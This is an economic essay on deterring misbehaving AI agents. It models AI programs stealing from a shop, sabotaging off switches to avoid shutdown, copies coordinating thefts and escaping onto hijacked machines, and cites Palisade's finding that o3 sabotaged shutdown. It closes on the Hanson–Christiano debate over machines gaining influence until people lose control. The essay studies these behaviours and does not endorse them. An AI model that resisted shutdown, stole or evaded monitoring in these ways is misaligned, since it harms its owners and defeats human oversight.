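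The value of escaping shutdown is a suitable measure of the gain for a machine that must keep running to reach its goal, but not for a creator who can launch another copy. With a surplus of 4 per period, δ = 0.9 and h = 0.1, the shop's program would give up as much as about 15 to become impossible to switch off. The developer can relaunch it for 5 after each shutdown, or about 4.5 in present value. Resisting shutdown would save him that expense but lose him one period's surplus of 4, so it is worth at most 0.5 to him. A model of selection needs none of the five forms, since the machines in Ely and Szentes's market take resources from people without gaining anything themselves.

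### One order of milk

These differences are easiest to see when every program has the same job. Suppose demand for milk tomorrow is 60 crates, and each program knows this and can order from 0 to 100 crates.

The gain can be a fixed sum. For example, a supplier might offer the developer 40 for an order of all 100 crates. This exceeds 18, the largest gain the owner can deter, so the program orders 100. A program with a bias of 25 crates orders 85. A hostile program orders nothing, because 0 is further from 60 than 100 is. A program that values only its continued operation orders 60, since ordering the wrong amount of milk would not protect it from shutdown.

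The program with a proxy score has to divide its computing between forecasting demand and improving the appearance of its forecasts. Suppose it has 10 units, diverts d of them, and maximizes

8 log(10 − d) + 2 log(1 + d)

It diverts 1.2 units. Its orders are still right on average, but the errors are larger in both directions. If better forecasts became more valuable to the shop and the 8 rose to 20, it would divert nothing.

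The table shows what each program orders, first without a limit and then under the 75-crate limit that would be best for a bias of 25. The last column shows orders without a limit on a day when demand is only 30, assuming the supplier makes the same offer.

| Form of the gain | Demand 60, no limit | Demand 60, limit of 75 | Demand 30, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sum for ordering 100 | 100 | 60 | 100 |
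| Bias of 25 crates | 85 | 75 | 55 |
| Proxy score | about 60 | about 60 | about 30 |
| Pure opposition | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Escape from shutdown | 60 | 60 | 30 |

The upper limit on orders removes the problem entirely when the gain is a fixed sum, because the program can no longer place the order that earns the payment. When the gain is a bias, the limit removes only part of the problem. Against a hostile program, the owner would also need a minimum order, and the closer the two limits were, the less she could use an honest program's forecasts. Limits on orders would not improve the forecasts of a program that uses its computing to look good.

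Past orders can help her tell some of these programs apart. A constant surplus points to a bias, and an occasional order for the maximum points to outside payments. But a year of perfect orders could come from an honest program or from one that would disable its off switch if it could do so for less than 15.

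## Can fines, shutdown or pay keep such an agent honest?

The shop owner may never find out which kind of program she has, but she still has to decide how to treat it. She can threaten it with a fine or a shutdown, or pay it enough that it has something to lose. If the program acts for its developer, all three methods work through him, because he pays the fine, bears the cost of a relaunch and collects the fee. Their effect is less clear on a planner that seeks resources for its task, or on a line of copies that spreads because it earns more.

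### Fining a machine that doesn't want money

Lawyers and economists usually steer an agent by appealing to its self-interest, but Kolt argues that AI agents may not have any. By default they don't value money or personal freedom, so it is unclear how a fine or a prison sentence would deter them, and the same is true of bad publicity. Kolt quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who write that robots "will maximize whatever they are programmed to maximize". A penalty therefore deters a robot only if it reduces what the robot is programmed to maximize.

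Developers could make an agent care about money, but Kolt expects this to backfire. The philosopher Matthew Oliver, also quoted in the article, points out that if a program cares about its own resources, it has a conflict of interest whenever it works for someone else, which is the kind of conflict agency law exists to manage. A program that values its freedom also has a reason to resist being shut down.

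The program that the developer trained to raise recorded sales, for instance, gains nothing from taking the untraceable 40 and loses nothing from a fine. The developer could give fines an effect by adding one point to its payoff for each unit of money in its account. A fine of 10 would then lower its payoff by 10 points, but the theft would raise it by 40. He could instead deduct points for theft during training. That doesn't require rewarding the program for having money, but it works only for thefts that the training process can recognize.

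The objection is weaker for a planner that already has a use for money. The email program gets a point for each reply, and money buys replies, so a fine of 10 lowers its score by 10 points as long as enough customers are waiting. It already had a conflict of interest with its owner before anyone considered fining it.

A fine also needs something to take. Suppose the program has hidden the stolen money where no court can reach it. The owner will shut it down if she catches it, which costs it 36, and a court will then take a further amount F. Together these deter the theft if

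40 ≤ 0.5(36 + F)

so F must be at least 44, and the program must have that much in an account that a court can seize. If the court can recover the stolen 40 as well, another 4 is enough. A program that spends its compute as soon as it gets it has no savings, so the fine adds nothing to the threat of shutdown.

A line of copies that spreads by selection is also unlikely to have savings, because the copies that spend everything on new copies leave the most descendants. Suppose a court takes everything a thieving copy earned and stole in a period but lets it keep running. With a surplus of 4, a theft of 40 and an even chance of detection, each thieving copy has an average of 0.5 × (4 + 40) = 22 per period to spend on new copies, and each honest copy has 4. Stealing would spread if the theft were more than 4, whatever the price of a copy. The theft would have to be larger if the owner also removed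 the copies that were caught, especially if copies were expensive.

### Companies run by AI systems

*How to Count AIs* proposes letting AI systems control property so that courts have something to take away. Its algorithmic corporation is a company that people own and AI systems run. The company can hold property, sign contracts and be sued in its own name, and it owns the compute that its AI systems use. An AI manager receives a cryptographic key, and anything signed with that key is legally the company's act. The manager can give other systems narrower permissions, such as letting one copy spend up to $100 and another only inspect a network's settings. The company can't escape liability by claiming that a subordinate exceeded its instructions.

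If the company causes harm, a court takes some of its money. Its AI systems can then do less of what they are trying to do, even if the court doesn't know what that is.

The proposal doesn't remove the conflict of interest that worries Kolt, since the AI systems and the human owner may want to spend the same money on different things. *How to Count AIs* assumes that AI systems will have goals of their own whether or not the law lets them control property, and argues that giving them a legal way to gain resources makes illegal ways less attractive. It concedes that an owner could take all the profits as a dividend and close the company, but an owner whose company is doing well might prefer to let the AI systems use some of its assets, as a kind of salary. The deterrent depends partly on that choice, because systems that expect the owner to take all the spare assets anyway lose nothing if a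 court takes them first.

A court would also have to fine the right group of systems. The article gives the example of identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna always gets the blame. Betty can misbehave freely if she doesn't care about Anna. If each is content as long as either of them succeeds, punishing one of them is useless, because Anna will confess to Betty's crimes and give Betty her savings before a court can seize them. In that case, the law would have to treat the twins as a single agent. Copies of an AI system could be in either position, depending on whether they share a goal.

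In *How to Count AIs*, the company is supposed to settle this without anyone inspecting the systems' goals. A manager that gives broad permissions to a system with different goals may lose everything, so it has a reason to share control only with systems that share its goals. Companies whose managers choose badly will run out of money and close. The paper expects each surviving company to behave like one agent with coherent goals, and a court can fine that company.

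Such an agent will not necessarily be honest. If a company with only 30 in assets steals an untraceable 40 and has an even chance of being caught, its expected loss is 15. Competition would then favor companies that commit such thefts over equally well-run companies that don't. Requiring every company to hold a minimum amount of capital would help only if the minimum kept up with the largest theft available.

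Companies would also have reasons not to register. *How to Count AIs* predicts that many businesses will demand a partner they can sue, but a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never chose to deal with it, and a money launderer may prefer an anonymous partner. The article therefore argues that the law should eventually require registration and penalize businesses that deal with unregistered agents.

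The article offers an interactive simulation for readers who doubt that AI systems respond to penalties at all. In it, language models change their decisions as the legal consequences change. This suggests that a model can take a penalty into account when somebody describes it, but an agent in the middle of a long task would have to consider the penalty without anyone mentioning it.

### Shutdown when there are spare copies

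The threat of shutdown depends on whether the owner would carry it out. Kolt notes that switching off an AI agent may be too costly if important work depends on it. If shutting the program down for a week would cost the shop more than the theft did, the owner may keep it running after catching it stealing, which lowers p.

Copies weaken the threat of shutdown because one of them may do the work that the program leaves behind. A copy with access to stolen money could also still spend it. If the owner catches an email program with no copies before it has spent the stolen 40, and shuts it down, the money never buys a reply.

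Let r be the share of the program's future replies that its copies would send in its place. If they can also use the stolen money, the deterrence condition becomes

g ≤ pδ(1 − r)V

The table shows the largest gain the owner can deter in the shop, where p is 0.5, δ is 0.9 and V is 40.

| Situation | Largest gain deterred |
|---|---|
| No copies, and the program has not spent the money | 36 |
| A copy can spend the money but has no time for more customers | 18 |
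| A copy can also send half of the program's future replies | 9 |
| A copy can send all of them | 0 |

How busy the copies are matters more than how many there are, because even ten copies can't take over any work if they are all fully occupied with their own customers. A single idle copy may be able to take over all of it.

These figures assume that the program's payoff counts every reply, whoever sends it. If it counts only the program's own replies, copies are no substitute, and the owner can deter unspent gains of up to 36 no matter how many copies exist.

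An owner who can shut down all the copies together has a much stronger threat. Suppose ten copies with a shared goal work in ten shops, each with a continuation value of 40, and a single detection shuts down all ten. One copy that steals 40 puts 360 at risk, so the expected loss is 180 and the theft isn't worth it. But if all ten steal on the same night and spend the money immediately, they gain 400 and lose at most 360, so the theft pays even though someone is almost certain to notice.

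Some evidence suggests that language models distinguish between losing one copy and losing all of them. *How to Count AIs* describes a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of the first 100 runs. Palisade then told several models that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. The models that had already resisted shutdown resisted more. The article infers that at least some models care about their copies. But Palisade had also told them that the shutdown was permanent, which could matter to a model with no interest in copies. A clearer test would keep the shutdown permanent and vary only whether another copy was available to finish the task.

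Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its models, partly because some models try to avoid shutdown. If a stored copy makes shutdown a smaller loss for a model, the model has less reason to resist shutdown, but also less reason to behave well to avoid it. *How to Count AIs* adds that the promise can work only if the stored copy shares the goals of the agent being shut down. For the email program, the weights may not be enough without its instructions and memory.

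The article proposes shutting down the company rather than individual copies. Dissolving the company would take the money from every copy inside it. A copy of the weights that had escaped earlier would be harmless until it could pay for compute, and sellers of compute would prefer customers they could sue. But a copy running on a hijacked machine, as in Palisade's later replication tests, wouldn't need to buy compute.

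A line that spreads by selection loses only one copy with each shutdown, which matters little when copies are cheap.

### What honesty costs

At a pay of 10 per period, the owner can deter gains of up to 18. To deter a theft of 40, she has to raise the program's surplus s until the future it could lose is large enough. Since V = s/(1 − δ), the deterrence condition becomes

s ≥ g(1 − δ)/(pδ) = 40 × 0.1/0.45 ≈ 8.89

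The job still costs 6 to do, so she has to pay 14.89. The table shows how the figure changes with the owner's situation.

| Situation | Surplus needed | Pay needed |
|---|---|---|
| Even chance of detection | 8.89 | 14.89 |
| Certain detection | 4.44 | 10.44 |
| Even chance of detection, and the owner recovers the money when she detects the theft | 4.44 | 10.44 |
| Copies would send half of the program's future replies | 17.78 | 23.78 |
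| One chance in ten of detection | 44.44 | 50.44 |

The rise of 4.89 per period has a present value of 48.9 at the same discount factor, which is more than the 40 the owner would lose in a single theft. She does better to accept the risk if she expects only one such temptation, but the rise is well worth paying if the cash comes in every period. Better monitoring and recovery of the money are cheaper than the rise, provided they cost less than about 4.45 per period.

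Raising the developer's pay does little to deter him while he can relaunch the program for another client. A planner receives the raise as compute, and the effect depends on how it uses the extra compute.

A program could save its surplus to buy a copy of itself. Suppose a copy costs 50 and could earn the same surplus in another shop, starting next period. When shops leave their programs a surplus of 4, the copy would bring in replies worth 36 today, so the program wouldn't buy it. If every shop raises the surplus to 8.89, the copy is worth 80, so the program has both a reason to buy one and more to spend on it. If the copy later had time to take over half of the first program's customers, the surplus needed to deter a theft of 40 would double to 17.78.

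The owner could let the program spend its surplus on replies but not on copies, so it would still have something to lose. But she would have to check how the program used its compute, and if she could do that reliably, she might be able to watch the till as well.

Higher pay reduces the program's incentive to take the 40 in the till, but it also increases its incentive to sabotage the off switch, because the program has more to lose from a shutdown. At a 10 per cent risk of shutdown per period despite good behavior, a program with a surplus of 4 would give up about 15 to become impossible to switch off. With a surplus of 8.89, it would give up about 33.

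A line of copies responds much less to pay. When a copy costs 10 and the owner recovers what a detected thief took, honest copies multiply as fast as thieving ones only if the surplus reaches 30, which requires pay of 36. If thieves spend the stolen money on new copies before she notices, no pay is high enough, because a higher surplus helps honest and thieving copies equally.

### A contract paid in compute

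Su's plan, from November 2026, is the most detailed one for paying an AI agent. The agent gets a basic budget of compute, a bonus for each verified success, and a reserve that it receives only if it stays in service through a set number of reviews. The reserve resembles the bonds that Shapiro and Stiglitz suggested for workers, except that the agent builds it up from its earnings and needs no savings at the start.

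Su also derives how much an agent must value the future before it will work carefully. Suppose the bonus is 10 and the principal checks 80 per cent of the results. Careful work costs the agent 3 and succeeds 70 per cent of the time, while careless work costs 1 and succeeds half the time. The average payoffs are then

Careful work: 10 × 0.8 × 0.7 − 3 = 2.6

Careless work: 10 × 0.8 × 0.5 − 1 = 3

Careless work pays better today. If the agent loses all future bonuses after a verified failure, the formula says that careful work is worthwhile when

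δ ≥ (3 − 2.6)/3 ≈ 0.13

An agent with even a little continuity would pass this test. However, the proof assumes that careless work always ends the bonuses and careful work never does. The contract punishes failures, and even careful work fails 30 per cent of the time. Including those failures raises the threshold to about 0.56. If the principal checks only half the results, the original formula gives a threshold of 0.67, but the corrected condition fails at every discount factor below one. Su concludes that a long relationship can substitute for monitoring, but it is a poor substitute in this example because punishing bad luck reduces the future bonuses the agent can expect from careful work.

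Su tested the full plan in a simulation with 3,000 tasks per run. Removing the agent's continuity changed the return on resources by 0.1 per cent, and changing the bonus or the basic budget had no detectable effect. By contrast, the return fell by 79 per cent when tasks were not matched to suitable models. Su attributes the small effect of continuity to the bonus, which was already high enough to make effort worthwhile. A simulation with weaker checks and a smaller bonus would test the theory better, and Su calls it the most important follow-up. Even then, the simulated agent would be maximizing a payoff function that Su wrote.

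An experiment with two real language models covered 60 tasks under four conditions. Telling the models that their bonus and continued employment depended on success made no detectable difference. They succeeded on 87 per cent of tasks with the message and 90 per cent without it. In another condition, a stronger model handled the more valuable tasks with more room to think, and the models could try again after a failure. Success on scheduling tasks rose from 60 to 100 per cent. This gain shows the benefit of a better model and a second attempt, but it does not show whether a model works harder for a reward. Su writes that "we cannot pay a language model", and the experiment did not test either pay or continued employment.

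Su also warns that an agent with a valuable future may learn to protect that future from the people who could end it. One proposed safeguard is to make resets easy, so that the principal can wipe the agent's memory and record without negotiating. But an agent that expects frequent resets has little future to lose, so the principal has to rely more on monitoring.

### How large would the rents be?

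If pay keeps machines honest, they will receive more than their work costs. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano disagreed about whether that is dangerous. Christiano had described a future in which machines become very good at reaching goals that people can easily measure, such as fewer complaints to the police, at the expense of what people really want. Systems that seek influence would pass whatever tests people set and become entrenched. After enough of them failed together, people could not regain control.

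In the Overcoming Bias post, Hanson treats this as a claim about agency problems and finds no support for it in the research on them. He thinks rents and losses probably grow in proportion to the work people delegate, so if agents do twice as much, people's gains and their losses to imperfect delegation both roughly double. Christiano's story seemed to require losses to outgrow benefits by enough to leave people worse off than before.

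Hanson lists conditions that economists have found to make delegation harder, including hidden actions, noisy results, impatience and agents who can coordinate. Greater intelligence is not among them. Economic models usually assume that agents reason perfectly, and these agents still earn only modest rents. He gives the example of a twelve-year-old monarch who needs ministers. He thinks it is far from obvious that the child would do worse with more capable ministers, and suspects the child would do better.

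The shop example partly supports this argument. The deterrence condition has no term for intelligence, so a more capable program facing the same temptation and monitoring needs the same pay. But capability can change the other terms. If a cleverer program hides its thefts so well that the chance of detection falls from one half to one tenth, the pay needed to deter a theft of 40 rises from 14.89 to 50.44. Hanson's framework allows for this, since his list includes hidden actions. Cleverer monitoring programs could offset the drop in detection.

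Christiano has replied that his scenario doesn't need unusually large rents. Machines could earn ordinary rents, save them and gradually gain influence. The harm would come later, when they used that influence. He also thinks people care about both their wealth and their share of influence over the future.

Suppose people's wealth grows by 3 per cent a year. Each year machines receive rents equal to only 1 per cent of that wealth, save them all and earn 5 per cent on their savings. After 58 years, the machines own as much as people do, even though people are more than five times as rich as at the start.

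The result depends on who keeps the rents. Hanson has compared AI systems to slaves, whose earnings above subsistence went mostly to their owners. If owners took nine tenths of the machines' rents, the machines would need nearly 160 years to catch up. A system that its operator deletes after each task could save only if it had somewhere to leave the money. Hanson accepts that machines might one day own most capital but regards this as a familiar concern, separate from the claim that delegation itself will fail.

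The deterrence condition limits how far competition can reduce the rents, even though firms can copy a program cheaply and the copies could underbid one another. A program that does the owner's work for 6 has nothing to lose by stealing, so she could safely accept that offer only if the program left a deposit of 80 or she had other protection against theft.

### What the economic models leave out

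Economists' models can help to estimate the rents that Christiano's scenario starts from, but they are of little use for the rest of it because they don't cover what an agent does with its earnings. If an employee saves her wages, buys a gun and shoots her employer, the employer suffers a great loss, but it isn't an agency rent. Finding out whether rents are modest or large therefore doesn't settle whether Christiano's fears are justified.

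The literature also contains few cases like Hanson's child monarch, where the principal is less able than the agent. Most models make the two equally rational. When economists study a gap in ability, they usually make the principal abler, as when a company writes a contract that exploits a customer's mistakes. The absence of bad results for less able principals is therefore weak evidence that they would do well. The results of these models also depend heavily on their details, so economists would have to model a particular AI system doing a particular task before they could say how large its rents would be.

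Nearly all economic models also assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent, so they leave out harm from actions she hasn't thought of. The owner pays 14.89 because she believes the program can steal at most 40. If it finds a way to steal 400, that pay is too low to deter it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives a more extreme example, in which people ask a machine to make the oceans less acidic and it does so with a chemical reaction that uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the air.

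A few models include a principal who is unaware of something. In one, an employer doesn't know that a worker can raise short-run results in ways that reduce later profits. The worker does so, and the employer ends up worse off. But this follows almost directly from the assumption that the employer didn't know. A similar model of an AI system would show that an unforeseen action can be harmful, which nobody disputes, but not how likely designers are to overlook one.

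Hanson is unconvinced by these criticisms. He replies that real employers are constantly unaware of things their employees can do, and that economists would have had every reason to model this unawareness if models without it explained real agency problems badly. He doesn't accept that a model is useless because its conclusions follow quickly from its assumptions, and gives supply and demand as a counterexample. He also says that people could make the same complaint about unproven assumptions against any theory. His own claim was that the burden of argument falls on those who think AI will be radically different from the cases economists have studied.

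That demand is reasonable, but some parts of the argument meet it more easily than others. The ability to copy itself already clearly distinguishes a machine from an employee, who can't leave a duplicate to finish the work after being dismissed. Being far more intelligent than its principal would be another difference, but agency models take the technology as given, so they can't predict whether such a gap will open suddenly.

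Most of these models also assume that courts enforce contracts. This is plausible while AI systems are about as capable as people, or if other machines help with enforcement, but not if a system can overpower the institutions that would punish it. If a program can block every penalty, p is zero and no amount of pay will deter it from stealing. People might respond by refusing to use machines they can't hold to an agreement. But they would have to recognize the problem in time, and a program that expects to escape punishment later has a reason to keep its agreements until then.
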